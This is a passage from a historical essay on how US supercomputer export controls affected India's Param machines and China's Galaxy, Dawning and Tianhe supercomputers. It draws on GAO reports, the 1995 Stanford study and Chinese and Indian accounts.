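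Patnaik writes that "only the chips were imported", so the Indian contribution was the system design and software. The software ran to over a million lines, but C-DAC says that part of the Paras operating system came from Mach, an American research project, and that it wrote a later Fortran compiler with an American company.

The PACE engineers designed a chip called ANUCO, an arithmetic coprocessor with over 100,000 transistors that was three times as fast as the Motorola part it replaced. But India had no factory that could make it, and the foreign manufacturer was late. By the time test pieces arrived, newer processors had surpassed ANUCO and its main processor combined. Venkataraman concluded that a country needs manufacturing as well as design.

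India could get the Param's chips without much trouble. Dasgupta, a former official of the Indian space agency, points out in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing* that the transputer was English and so outside the American embargo. C-DAC also got the i860, which was American. Dasgupta credits the sanctions with pushing engineers to try alternatives like the transputer. His agency used an eight-processor Param to cut the time needed to process a satellite radar image from eight hours to 40 minutes. The older computer was a VAX-11/780, a 1977 model, so almost any new machine would have been a large improvement.

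### Was it 28 times as powerful as a Cray?

Auerbach wrote that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. That figure seems to come from dividing the Param's theoretical peak by the Cray's. One X-MP processor had a peak of about 210 megaflops, and 28 times that is 5.9 gigaflops, close to the 6 gigaflops that a trade bulletin claimed for the largest Param 8600.

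That version had 64 i860s and 256 transputers. The 1.5 gigaflops given by Goodman and colleagues is probably for a machine a quarter of the size, with 16 i860s and 64 transputers. At 80 megaflops per i860 and 4.25 per transputer, the larger version comes to 6.2 gigaflops and the smaller to 1.55. Even these totals are too high, because they count the arithmetic of transputers that were busy passing messages.

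The advantage mostly disappears on real work. Patnaik gives 100 to 200 megaflops for a Param 8600 with 16 nodes, each made up of an i860 and its transputers. If a machine four times as large ran four times as fast, which is optimistic, it would sustain 400 to 800 megaflops. That is two to four times the *peak* of one X-MP processor. The Cray also fell short of its peak on real programs, but it usually came closer, and its users had to rewrite less code. The nuclear centre's parallel computer, Anupam, did worse than the Param on one standard test, reaching 52 megaflops with eight i860s, about 7% of the peak Patnaik gives for them.

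Engineers adapted the weather service's own program to the Param, Flosolver and Anupam, which allowed a direct comparison with the Cray. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the Param version but by then worked for Cray's parent company, said in Down To Earth in 1996 that the results were not exact and the speed-up was poor. Vijay Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, replied that the program was meant for a Cray and that the Param had met the benchmarks anyway. Flosolver had run the program more slowly on four processors than the Cray did, but its makers expected to match the Cray with eight, for 5 million rupees instead of 200 million. If they were right, the Indian machines were much cheaper for this job, but far from 28 times as powerful.

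The best American machines were much faster than India's. In 1993 a Connection Machine CM-5 at Los Alamos, which linked about a thousand commodity processors, had a peak speed of 131 gigaflops, roughly twenty times that of the largest Param.

### The company's complaint and the critic's reply

Lisa Kjaer of Cray asked why an Indian buyer would now choose a Cray over a cheaper machine that needed no hard currency and supported India's own industry. The Param would have had all of these advantages even without export controls. Many buyers who could pay $350,000 for a Param could probably never have afforded a Cray. Kjaer's complaint that the government had created a competitor is strongest for the few large institutions that could afford one.

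The competition never became large. Down To Earth counted 24 sales by October 1993, four of them abroad, and three years later the total was only 30. According to Computerworld, C-DAC had installed 52 machines by about 2002. Seven of those were outside India, four in Russia and one each in Canada, Germany and Singapore. Auerbach and Goodman and colleagues also mention Britain, which is missing from this later count. At $350,000 each, the first 30 would have brought in about $10.5 million, perhaps half the cost of the first three years of development.

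Milhollin had answered the commercial argument in 1990. Cray had sold about 140 supercomputers in the United States and about 100 to allies and developed countries, and he called the few sales to risky countries "a drop in the bucket". His later claim that the Param vindicated the policy was partly right, since Indian scientists did have weaker machines for several years. But the policy achieved less than he wanted, because India could use its own computers in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission and, as Auerbach noted, could sell them to Iran, Iraq or Libya. C-DAC reported no buyers in those countries.

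### Did the Param bring Cray back?

By 1996 Cray, now part of Silicon Graphics, was selling in India again. Bhatkar suspected that the Americans wanted to smother the local industry, and C-DAC had already lost some engineers to Silicon Graphics. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre was planning to buy a Cray, although it had built Anupam. H. K. Kaura, who ran its computer division, said it needed the Cray for high-speed jobs that its own machines could do only after modification. C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, feared that laboratories would neglect their own development once they had Crays and that the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model.

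India would probably have had Crays on sale by 1996 even if C-DAC had never built the Param. There is little point in refusing a country what it can make for itself, and American officials did take foreign machines into account when they set their thresholds. But Johnston attributes the big relaxation of 1993, when the definition of a supercomputer rose from 195 to 2,000 Mtops, to faster workstations and lobbying by American computer makers. The rules of 1995 are better evidence that the Param made little difference. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* reports that they put India in the same tier as Pakistan and Vietnam, with the same limit of 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers, though neither of those countries had anything like the Param.

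The weather service, NCMRWF, whose needs had started the dispute, kept buying foreign machines. Ahmed reported in *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* that C-DAC and Cray were competing to supply its next computer. Delivery from the United States was slow enough that members of parliament asked about it, as the Lok Sabha's *Super Computer Deal* (2000) records. The service received Crays in 2001 and 2006, then two IBM machines, and a third Cray in 2017.

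### From the Param to the present

C-DAC gave up the transputer in the mid-1990s and designed its next machines to take new processors as better ones came out. The Param 9000 of 1994 used Sun's SuperSPARC. With 16 processors it had a peak of 0.96 gigaflops, while a 16-processor machine from Silicon Graphics had 5.76. C-DAC also promised a teraflops computer by 1998 but finished it about four years late. That computer, the Param Padma, used IBM Power4 processors and was priced at about $5 million. C-DAC had used American processors to build a machine rated at around 500,000 Mtops, at a time when American firms could freely sell India complete computers only up to 190,000.

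By peak speed, C-DAC stayed five or six years behind the frontier for two decades.

| Indian machine | Peak speed | First comparable machine elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Param 8000, 1991 | 1 gigaflops | Cray-2, 1985 | 6 years |
| Param 10000, 1998 | 100 gigaflops | CM-5, 1993 | 5 years |
| Param Padma, about 2002 | 1 teraflops | ASCI Red, 1996 | about 6 years |
| Param Yuva II, 2013 | 524 teraflops | Blue Gene/L, 2007 | about 6 years |

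C-DAC did not close the gap with the fastest machines, though a steady lag in years is respectable when those machines become a thousand times faster in about a decade. Much of the progress in the table came from Sun, IBM and Intel, whose processors C-DAC bought. C-DAC's main contribution to the hardware was the network between the processors. It designed the network's communication chips itself and had the ones for the Padma made abroad.

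In 2015 the government began the National Supercomputing Mission, with 45 billion rupees (about $700 million at the time) over seven years and a goal of roughly 50 petaflops across the country. C-DAC and the Indian Institute of Science run it. The planners wanted most subsystems to come from Indian factories. By late 2019 the mission had installed three machines, the largest of about 1.6 petaflops. India still bought its fastest computers abroad. The top two in 2018 were both Cray XC40s (Feldman, 2018, *India installs multi petaflop supercomputers at two weather and climate centers*). In Kuvelkar's 2019 ranking, the third was another Cray, owned by the Indian Institute of Science, and C-DAC's own best machine came seventh.

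The weather service's current computer, Arunika, comes from the French firm Bull and has AMD processors. TOP500's *Arunika* lists it at 5.94 petaflops, 293rd in the November 2026 ranking of the world's 500 fastest machines. El Capitan, the American machine that led the ranking in 2025, is about 300 times as fast. C-DAC now designs servers for some of the mission's newer machines, but fits them with Intel processors. It has also been developing a supercomputer processor, the AUM, which uses cores from the British firm Arm and is to be made in Taiwan. As of late 2026, no large Indian supercomputer appears to run on it.

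## How else did restricted countries get computing power?

India's weather service kept importing computers after India had the Param, and by the late 1990s many other buyers in restricted countries were also importing them. In the 21 months after the United States eased its controls in January 1996, American firms exported 3,967 machines rated at about 2,000 Mtops or more. *Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows where those machines went and gives American officials' estimates of the best machines that China, Russia and India had built.

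| Country | American machines bought, January 1996 to September 1997 | Best home-grown machine, American estimate (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 77 | about 2,500 |
| Russia | 28 | no more than 2,000 |
| India | 19 | about 2,000 |

China's imports averaged 3,100 Mtops, so a typical American machine in China was faster than the best Chinese one that officials could confirm, though China had announced an unconfirmed machine of 13,000 Mtops. The Indian figure is uncertain because India did not let American officials test the Param, and the figure may describe an older model than the Param 10000 of 1998. But C-DAC had sold only about 30 Params of all sizes by 1996, and most were much slower than 2,000 Mtops. By 1997 all three countries were probably getting more of their fast computing from imports than from their own builders.

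A weapons programme needs only a few computers, so a count of home-grown machines can understate their value to it. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, made this point at a Senate hearing in September 1998, saying of China and India that "the issue is whether they can make a dozen of them" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He added that some Indian officials said they had used Indian computers to analyse that year's nuclear tests.

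Few restricted buyers turned to other foreign suppliers. Two of the three Japanese makers told GAO that they had sold no such machines to the group of countries that included China, India and Russia, and the third gave figures only by region. One German firm had made several sales. Reinsch warned that South Korean, Taiwanese and European firms would enter the market within nine to twelve months if Washington shut American firms out. His forecast went untested because Washington kept loosening the rules.

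Buying a large computer was harder during the Cold War, but still possible. Under President Ford, the American firm Control Data got permission to sell several of its Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, according to Goodman and colleagues. The Carter and Reagan administrations later cancelled a number of such sales, partly in response to the invasion of Afghanistan.

### How a computer becomes impossible to control

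The 1996 rules drew heavily on the 1995 Stanford study *Building on the Basics*. The Commerce and Defense Departments wanted a new definition of a supercomputer and gave the study's authors about three months to produce one.

Goodman and colleagues began with three premises that had to hold if the controls were to make sense:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need a fast computer.
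- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
- Fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

If either of the first two premises fails, there is no reason for controls, and if the third fails, the controls don't work. The authors thought there was a strong case that all three held during the Cold War.

The third premise sets a lower bound for the threshold, which is the speed of the fastest machine a determined buyer can get despite the controls, either from domestic builders or because Western firms sell too many to track. Restricting machines at or below that speed is pointless.

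Six traits make a machine hard to track. A small machine is easy to move and needs no special room. An old one may have changed hands, and one maker estimated that customers removed half of its systems within four years. If the owner can add processors, a machine can leave the factory below the limit and end up above it. Machines sold in large numbers are also harder to track, though makers' estimates of how many units they could follow ranged from about 200 to several thousand. When a maker sells through dealers, no single firm can follow the machine all the way from factory to user. A low starting price widens the market, and many university and company departments could buy a machine from their own budgets if it cost less than about half a million dollars.

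Silicon Graphics' Challenge series had most of these traits. In 1994 one model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. Several thousand Challenge machines were in use, and the company could not know how many processors each one now had.

A second-hand market takes time to develop, so the study assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale. That made forecasting fairly easy, because the uncontrollable machines of 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

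The upper bound on the threshold comes from the first premise. The authors asked engineers for the smallest computer that could do each military job, which was often much smaller than the one they were using. One group of research and design jobs started at about 7,000 Mtops. Another group, of military operations such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed about 10,000. A threshold above 7,000 would therefore have lifted controls on computers powerful enough for some of these jobs.

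A sensible threshold exists only while the lower bound is below the upper one. In mid-1995 the lower bound was about 5,000 Mtops and the upper about 7,000. The study forecast that uncontrollable machines would be able to do the first group of jobs by 1997 and the second before 2000. A given job does not need a more powerful computer as time passes, and better software often lets a less powerful one do it, so only new and more demanding military uses could keep the upper bound above the lower one.

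### Ordinary machines overtake the home-grown ones

Some non-Western countries had once built faster computers than the Western ones whose export nobody could control. Goodman and colleagues found that by 1995 these Western machines had overtaken most, if not all, of the Russian, Chinese and Indian ones. The Western machines were mainly workstations and servers with several processors sharing one memory, and their performance had grown about a hundredfold in three years.

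Builders in the restricted countries had relied on low engineering wages and on combining many processors at a time when most Western machines had few. Now Western makers were combining processors too, and they got better chips sooner. Competition was lowering the price of Western machines so quickly that low wages no longer made up the difference. The authors thought governments might still pay for domestic projects because engineers learned from them, but that the projects were unlikely to make financial sense.

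This limits how much a refusal can have helped the Param. The controls stopped Cray from selling to some of C-DAC's customers, but they could not stop Silicon Graphics for long. C-DAC delivered its first full machine in 1991, so its protection from faster imports lasted about four years.

### Was the study right?

GAO objected that the study gave no data to show that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops could not be controlled, such as how many were in use or what it would cost to track them. It also objected that the study did not assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, although the government had asked for this. A House select committee under Christopher Cox, which investigated China's acquisition of American technology, repeated both criticisms.

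GAO officials told the Senate hearing that the authors thought their evidence was sufficient but were less sure that they had defined "uncontrollable" precisely enough. Reinsch said the authors also had confidential sales data from companies, which they were not allowed to publish. On the other objection, the authors said the government did not have enough information for such an assessment, and GAO accepted that they could not have made one without it.

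GAO and Reinsch disagreed most about what it means for a computer to be available. GAO argued that restricted countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers, because American firms dominated the world market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. Reinsch replied that this was the wrong question, because thousands of American machines were already abroad, often in countries that did not enforce American rules on resale.

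Reinsch's department had an interest in exports, but his sales figures fit the study's forecast fairly well. By 1998 makers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 Mtops, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above that. If makers lose track of machines after selling somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, the limit of control was probably near 10,000 Mtops. These figures show only what restricted buyers could have obtained. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American machine beyond the legal limit.

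In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". By then it was hard to find a military use that strongly met all three premises: the use was extremely important, a country of concern was likely to pursue it effectively, and lacking a computer whose export could be controlled would set that country back severely.

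### What a buyer gained by waiting

In early 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to raise the export limits, because her company was now making workstations that counted as supercomputers. The government raised the limits in 1994 and repeatedly after that. The main increases are listed below.

| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputer, subject to special safeguards |
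| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputer, subject to special safeguards |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Licence needed above this for civilian buyers in China, India and Russia (2,000 for military buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licence needed above this for civilian and military buyers alike |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Licence needed above this for civilian and military buyers alike |

Organisations on the Entity List still needed licences below these limits, but most other buyers could wait for the limits to rise. Cray's fastest computer of 1991, the C90, had up to 16 processors. Goodman and colleagues rate a single processor at 1,437 Mtops, seven times the threshold at the time. From January 1996 an ordinary Chinese or Indian buyer could import a machine of that speed without a licence. All 16 processors have a combined rating of at most 23,000 Mtops, and the limit rose above that in August 2000.

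The wait was therefore a little over four years for the small version and nearly nine for the large one. C-DAC, which built its own machines, was usually five or six years behind. By 1998 an ordinary PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II was rated at 408 Mtops, about twice the peak speed of the Cray that India's weather service had received in 1989.

Between 1991 and 2002 the export control threshold rose almost a thousandfold, roughly as fast as the world's best computers improved. A buyer that only waited would have stayed about equally far behind. But waiting required no engineers or development budget, so a country that was refused a computer had an alternative to building one.

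### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers who needed computing power quickly could connect many ordinary computers in a cluster and split a problem among them. The computers were sold openly, and some of the software was free on the internet. The weak point was the network, which in 1995 was typically ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a purpose-built parallel machine, both in how much data it carried and in how long each message took.

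Clusters therefore worked well for problems such as image analysis, where each computer could work on its own part for a long time, but badly for weather forecasting, where the computers had to exchange results constantly. In the tests that Goodman and colleagues cite, many programs ran faster on up to 8 or 12 workstations, but few gained much from more. They accepted that nobody could control clusters but did not use them to set the lower bound, because a cluster was less useful than a single machine with the same rating.

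Five years later clusters had become much larger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that builders had reached about 70,000 Mtops with readily available parts, equal to the combined rating of about 170 Pentium II computers of 1998. This was two and a half times the limit the government had just set. GAO now called the whole control system ineffective, two years after it had criticised the Stanford study for calling certain machines uncontrollable. GAO's grounds differed from the study's, which concerned single machines.

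Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters. Running one was harder, because without a manufacturer's software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data, staff had to do much of this by hand. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India next to one of a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina. Clemson built a cluster even though it could have bought any computer it could afford, so the Indian cluster is poor evidence that export controls forced the centre to build its own.

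Clusters are also hard to classify as either home-built or imported, because their builders design the system themselves but may buy every part and copy much of the software. A country that assembled a cluster after being refused a supercomputer got its computing power sooner and more cheaply than India had with the Param, but its engineers learned less.

### American machines at weapons sites

In 1997 members of Congress learned that the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American high-performance computers. One Russian weapons laboratory had received 17 of them illegally. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million.

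Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to China, Russia, India or about 50 other countries in the same group. Government agencies then had ten days to demand a licence. Officials also had to check on each of these machines after delivery, and the president had to justify any further rise in the threshold to Congress. Even so, the threshold for civilian buyers quadrupled within three years.

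A Russian weapons laboratory acquired American computers even though American suppliers were not supposed to serve it. It had better reasons than almost any other buyer to want a domestic computer, and Russian engineers had already built one, the MKP, but the MKP was out of production by then.

### The countries that critics seldom cite

Critics of export controls usually cite India and China, which built well-known supercomputers. They rarely mention Israel, Brazil, Pakistan or Iran, which were also restricted to some degree. If other countries faced similar restrictions and built little, the critics' sample is biased, because countries that didn't build supercomputers get less attention.

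Israel, which was in the same export-control group as China and India, bought American machines. GAO counted 48 imports between January 1996 and September 1997, 18 of them under individual licences. They averaged about 4,200 Mtops, more than those China imported, and their combined rating was 84% of China's total. Brazil, which needed licences only above 10,000 Mtops, bought 70. By then the American market was open enough to both countries that they had little need to build their own.

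Pakistan faced the same limits as India and bought far fewer machines. GAO does not list its purchases separately, but Pakistan was not among the group's five largest customers, so it bought at most 13. It may not have needed many, since a personal computer is enough to design a simple nuclear weapon. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Iran was under a virtual embargo on American computers of any useful size, yet it was not among the first to have a home-grown supercomputer, which suggests that refusal alone was not enough to produce one. In 2007 Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran announced a cluster of 216 processors from the American firm AMD, with a theoretical peak of 860 gigaflops. The American ASCI Red had reached that speed in 1996, so Iran was about eleven years behind, compared with about six for India's Param Padma.

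These four cases cannot show whether export controls sped up home-grown computing. GAO counted American exports, not local projects, so any of these countries may have built little-noticed parallel computers. Iran also had a smaller computer industry than India and might have lagged just as far without an embargo. But among the countries compared here, the best-known home-grown machines came from Russia, China and India, which all had large scientific establishments and, apart from the Soviet Union before about 1990, could use Western chips. Iran faced the strictest refusal of the four seldom-cited countries, and nothing in its case suggests that refusal alone speeds up home-grown computing.

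## How did China catch up before 2015?

China's first supercomputer, in 1983, was seven years behind the frontier. In 2010 a Chinese machine was the fastest in the world. China began under much the same Western embargo as the Soviet Union, but the 2010 machine used American processors.

### The Galaxy machines

A military university in Changsha, now called the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), began work on the first Chinese supercomputer in 1978. According to Goodman and colleagues, it aimed to build a machine like the Cray-1. The machine, Galaxy-1, passed its state tests in 1983 with a speed of about 100 megaflops. It was slightly faster than the Elbrus-2, which Soviet industry put into production about two years later.

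Galaxy-2 took from 1986 to 1992 to develop, and by then China had fallen further behind. Chinese sources usually credit the machine with a billion operations a second, and the National University of Defense Technology (2015) lists it as China's first gigaflops system. *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994), a declassified US intelligence assessment by the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, cites a Chinese figure of only 400 megaflops. It also notes that the machine's clock ticked every 20 nanoseconds, compared with every 12.5 for the Cray-1. Four processors that each finish two calculations per tick would reach 400 megaflops, so the billion probably includes simpler operations.

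China's weather service ordered a Galaxy-2 in 1988 and began using it in October 1993. Less than a year later, the analysts wrote that Western workstations costing under $100,000 were about as fast. But they still thought the Galaxy-2 was adequate for weather forecasting and for modelling nuclear weapons. Chinese weapons designers had already used the weather service's machine for some work, probably to practise for the one their own institute was expecting that November.

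For Galaxy-3 the university switched to Western microprocessors. It unveiled the machine in 1997, with a rating of somewhere between 10,000 and 13,000 Mtops. (The university's own timeline puts Galaxy-3 in 2000 and calls it a teraflops system, which may refer to a later version.)

### The Dawning line

A second group, funded by the 863 Programme, started with foreign processors. The programme was a state fund for advanced technology that began in 1986. Its computing experts originally planned to build "intelligent" computers like those of Japan's fifth-generation project, which were meant to run programs written as logical rules. In 1990 the programme set up a research centre for intelligent computers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

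The centre's director, Li Guojie, and his fellow experts soon dropped the plan. They decided that a computer that did not follow industry standards had no future, according to Fu Xianghe's history of the Dawning machines, *曙光高性能计算机的创新历程与启示* (付, 2009). They chose to combine commercial microprocessors instead, partly because the hardest remaining problems would then be in software, where Chinese engineers were at less of a disadvantage.

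The first machine, Dawning-1, got 2 million yuan (about $360,000) in 1992. Parts took a long time to reach China and the centre lacked tools, so it sent five engineers to work in Silicon Valley for 11 months. They returned in February 1993 with half-tested circuit boards. Dawning-1, which used Motorola processors, was ready that October. Chinese supercomputers of the 1980s had taken five or six years to build.

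The table gives theoretical peak speeds for the main Chinese machines.

| Chinese machine | Peak speed | Main processors | First comparable machine elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-1, 1983 | 100 megaflops | Chinese design | Cray-1, 1976 | 7 years |
| Galaxy-2, 1992 | 400 megaflops | Chinese design | Cray X-MP, 1983 | 9 years |
| Dawning 1000, 1995 | 2.5 gigaflops | Intel | Cray Y-MP, 1988 | 7 years |
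| Galaxy-3, 1997 | 10–13 gigaflops | Western | Cray C90, 1991 | 6 years |
| Dawning 4000A, 2004 | 11 teraflops | AMD | ASCI White, 2000 | 4 years |
| Dawning 5000A, 2008 | 230 teraflops | AMD | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 3 years |
| Tianhe-1, 2009 | 1.2 petaflops | Intel, AMD | Roadrunner, 2008 | 1 year |
| Tianhe-1A, 2010 | 4.7 petaflops | Intel, Nvidia | none | 0 |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 54.9 petaflops | Intel | none | 0 |

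Even if Galaxy-2 was a gigaflops machine, it lagged by seven years, as Galaxy-1 had, so China had not narrowed the gap in nine years.

### What was Chinese in Tianhe

NUDT began the Tianhe project in 2005 and at first planned to use its own processor, the FT-64. This was a stream processor, a chip that applies the same few operations to long runs of data. The university tested it in 2006 and evaluated a prototype with 1,024 nodes in 2007. But when it built Tianhe-1 in 2009, it bought graphics processors from ATI, a brand of the American firm AMD, to do this work instead, even though its own chip had worked, at least in a prototype.

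Tianhe-1A followed in 2010. Each of its 7,168 computing nodes had two Intel processors and one Nvidia graphics processor. *The TianHe-1A Supercomputer* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2011), the designers' account of the machine, puts the peak of one node at about 656 gigaflops, of which the Nvidia chip supplied 515. Across all the nodes, that comes to 4.7 petaflops, the machine's entire official peak.

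The machine also had 2,048 Chinese FT-1000 processors, but they ran the service nodes, where users prepare and submit their work, and contributed nothing to that figure. The FT-1000 was compatible with SPARC, an instruction set from the American firm Sun.

The most important Chinese part was the interconnect, the network that carries data between the nodes. Tianhe-1 had used InfiniBand, a commercial network, but NUDT designed two chips to replace it in Tianhe-1A. One, the network interface chip, copies data directly from one node's memory to another's, so the processors can keep calculating. The other, a routing chip, passes the data along and has 16 ports; more ports per chip mean fewer stops between nodes. A message took 1.57 microseconds to get across, and each link could carry 160 gigabits a second, counting both directions, which was faster than the InfiniBand of the day.

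Tianhe-2 also combined foreign and Chinese technology. Each of its 16,000 nodes had two Intel Xeon processors and three Intel accelerators, while the interconnect, operating system and front-end processors were Chinese, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). It scored 33.86 petaflops on Linpack, the test that decides the ranking, nearly twice the score of the American machine Titan. It appeared two years ahead of schedule, according to TOP500's *June 2013* (2013).

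Tsay (2013), in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, was not very impressed by Tianhe-2 as Chinese innovation. Earlier reports had suggested that Chinese processors would power the whole machine, but they ended up only in the front end. Tsay considered the interconnect the most innovative of the Chinese parts. Experts at the San Diego Supercomputer Center told him that American firms could have built an equally fast machine if someone had paid for it. Tianhe-2 reportedly cost 2.4 billion yuan, or $390 million, compared with about $100 million for Titan. Intel apparently helped by discounting its chips by nearly 70%, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

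China had also spent too little on software. Tsay cites an estimate that software got less than 10% of Chinese supercomputing money, while the American software budget was about a third the size of the hardware budget. Some Chinese supercomputers stood idle for long periods. So although the machines really were fast, first place on a benchmark overstates how far Chinese scientists had caught up.

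### Did access close the gap?

China's lag was longest in 1992, when its fastest machine used Chinese-designed processors and Western controls were strict. It shrank after Chinese builders turned to American processors and the United States loosened its export controls. The gap in speed also grew and then shrank. The best Cray was about four times as fast as China's Galaxy-1 in 1983 and forty times as fast as Galaxy-2 in 1992. In mid-2004, the world's fastest machine, Japan's Earth Simulator, was less than four times as fast as China's Dawning 4000A.

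This is fairly good evidence that access to American processors helped China catch up more than being refused them did. The processors improved enormously in those years, and Chinese builders who could buy them got the improvement at once. If they had to design their own, they could spend six years on a machine that a workstation would match soon after delivery.

Access to American processors can't be the whole explanation, though, because India's C-DAC bought them too, yet it was no closer to the frontier in 2013 than in 2002. The obvious difference is money. To catch up using American processors, the Chinese government had to buy tens of thousands of them, and Tianhe-2 alone cost more than half of what India budgeted in 2015 for seven years of supercomputing across the whole country.

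### Had refusal built the teams?

Export controls may still have helped China catch up by pushing its engineers to learn to build supercomputers. Anyone with enough money could order Intel chips, but few countries had engineers who could design a network for thousands of them. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built Tianhe-1A, had been building fast machines for three decades, in the early years because China could not buy them. Tianhe-1A's communication software, Galaxy Express, shared its name with NUDT's earlier Galaxy supercomputers.

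The weather service's order supports this reply. The American analysts judged that its forecasters would "almost certainly" have preferred a Cray, because most of the world's weather centres used Crays and shared programs for them. If Cray had been free to sell to China in 1988, Galaxy-2 might have lost its first customer, so the export controls probably did help keep the Changsha team in work.

Export controls did not create Chinese computing, however. *“两弹一星”与中国计算机* (Xu and Si, 2025) traces China's computer engineers to a national science plan of the 1950s and to the programmes for nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. Western governments would not have sold computers for those programmes under any plausible policy, so China would have needed some engineers of its own even if controls on civilian sales had been much looser.

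The Dawning team also shows that designers could learn another way. Li Guojie staffed it mostly with recent master's and doctoral graduates, some of whom learned how to build a multiprocessor computer in California. Dawning had a machine in the world's top ten in June 2004, five years before NUDT got there with Tianhe-1. If refusal had been essential for training good designers, NUDT should have been well ahead.

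### The glass room

Many Chinese accounts tell of an imported American computer that Chinese scientists could use only under guard. Fu gives the fullest version. Around 1990, a geophysical company in China's state oil industry needed a high-performance computer to search for oil. The United States agreed to the sale on condition that the company use the machine only for that purpose. The computer stood in a room with transparent walls. American engineers held the key and could see from outside everything the Chinese staff did. Song Jian, who ran the State Science and Technology Commission, is supposed to have called the glass room a disgrace for China.

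India accepted a safeguard plan for its weather computer. The analysts who assessed Galaxy-2 thought safeguards for a Cray at the Chinese weather service could detect misuse but not prevent it.

The evidence for the glass walls and the key is weaker. Fu was writing almost twenty years later and cites no source, and no available American document seems to confirm the story. Something similar may well have happened, since the purpose of these agreements was close supervision, but the details could easily have been embellished in retelling.

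### Did the West give way when China built its own?

The other popular claim is that Western governments dropped their restrictions as soon as China had an equivalent machine. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), in *从零起步的超越 不亚于两弹一星的贡献* (2014), reported that on the third day after Dawning-1 appeared, in October 1993, CoCom lifted its ban on computers capable of a billion operations a second. Fu also says the ban was lifted on the third day, but after the Dawning 1000 appeared in 1995, and by the United States rather than CoCom. Neither account cites a document. Because they agree on the third day but differ on the machine, the year and the government, the story is probably more legend than fact.

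The known decisions don't fit either version. The Clinton administration announced its first big increase in the supercomputer threshold in September 1993, a month before Dawning-1 was ready. Dawning-1 is also usually rated at 640 million operations per second, not a billion. Washington announced the next big change in October 1995, the same year as the Dawning 1000, but GAO noted that this decision rested on the Stanford study of Western machines whose export could not be controlled.

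In principle, a Chinese machine could have changed the limit, but by 1995 those Western machines were faster than China's, so the limit depended on them instead. In 1998, GAO still believed that Chinese machines had limited capabilities.

The weather service is the closest to a real example of a Chinese machine prompting the United States to relax its controls. It began using its Galaxy-2 in October 1993, and in November the Clinton administration agreed to let China buy a Cray for weather forecasting. The Galaxy-2 could have prompted that decision, but the administration was trying to improve relations with Beijing before a meeting of the two presidents, which explains it at least as well.

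Fu quotes a more modest case made by Ji Fusheng, a former science ministry official. Ji noted that GAO had listed Dawning among China's own computers in 1998, and that the American export limit at the time roughly matched the Dawning model on sale. He called the match a coincidence. It holds only for the limit on military buyers, since the limit for civilian buyers was much higher.

Ji also thought that foreign firms had cut their prices when they bid against Dawning, and that this had saved customers far more than the state had spent on the machines. He gave no figures, but a domestic computer seems more likely to have lowered prices than to have changed American law, because a firm that might lose an order has a direct reason to charge less.

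### Chinese processors before 2015

China had at least three processor programmes for servers and supercomputers well before 2015, when the United States refused to supply Intel chips for China's leading machines.

Work on the Loongson processor began in 2001 at the Academy of Sciences institute where Dawning had started. By 2002 Dawning was selling a server with a Loongson processor, which Science and Technology Daily presented as the first product that was Chinese from the processor to the operating system. Later funding came from the 863 Programme and from a separate state project for high-end chips and basic software. Loongson processors went into firewalls and government systems, where buyers cared more about security than speed.

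Loongson chips did less well in supercomputers. In 2009 Fu expected the next big Dawning machine, the Dawning 6000, to use them. But when the machine ranked second in the world in June 2010, under the name Nebulae, it used Intel and Nvidia processors.

NUDT also had its own line of processors, FeiTeng, which included the FT-64, the FT-1000 and the FT-1500. The FT-1500 was used in the front end of Tianhe-2. Just after Tianhe-1A took first place, China Daily (2010) reported that the team behind it also wanted to develop new CPUs and graphics processors. Phytium, a company founded in 2014, took over the commercial side of this work.

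The Sunway programme, based in Wuxi, got furthest. It had its first processor in 2006, and in 2011 its BlueLight supercomputer reached a peak of about 1.1 petaflops with some 8,700 Chinese-designed processors, three years after Roadrunner had passed that speed. No earlier machine with Chinese-designed processors had come so close to the world's fastest. Other Chinese groups were freely buying from Intel and Nvidia at the time, so China developed a competitive processor without being cut off from foreign suppliers.

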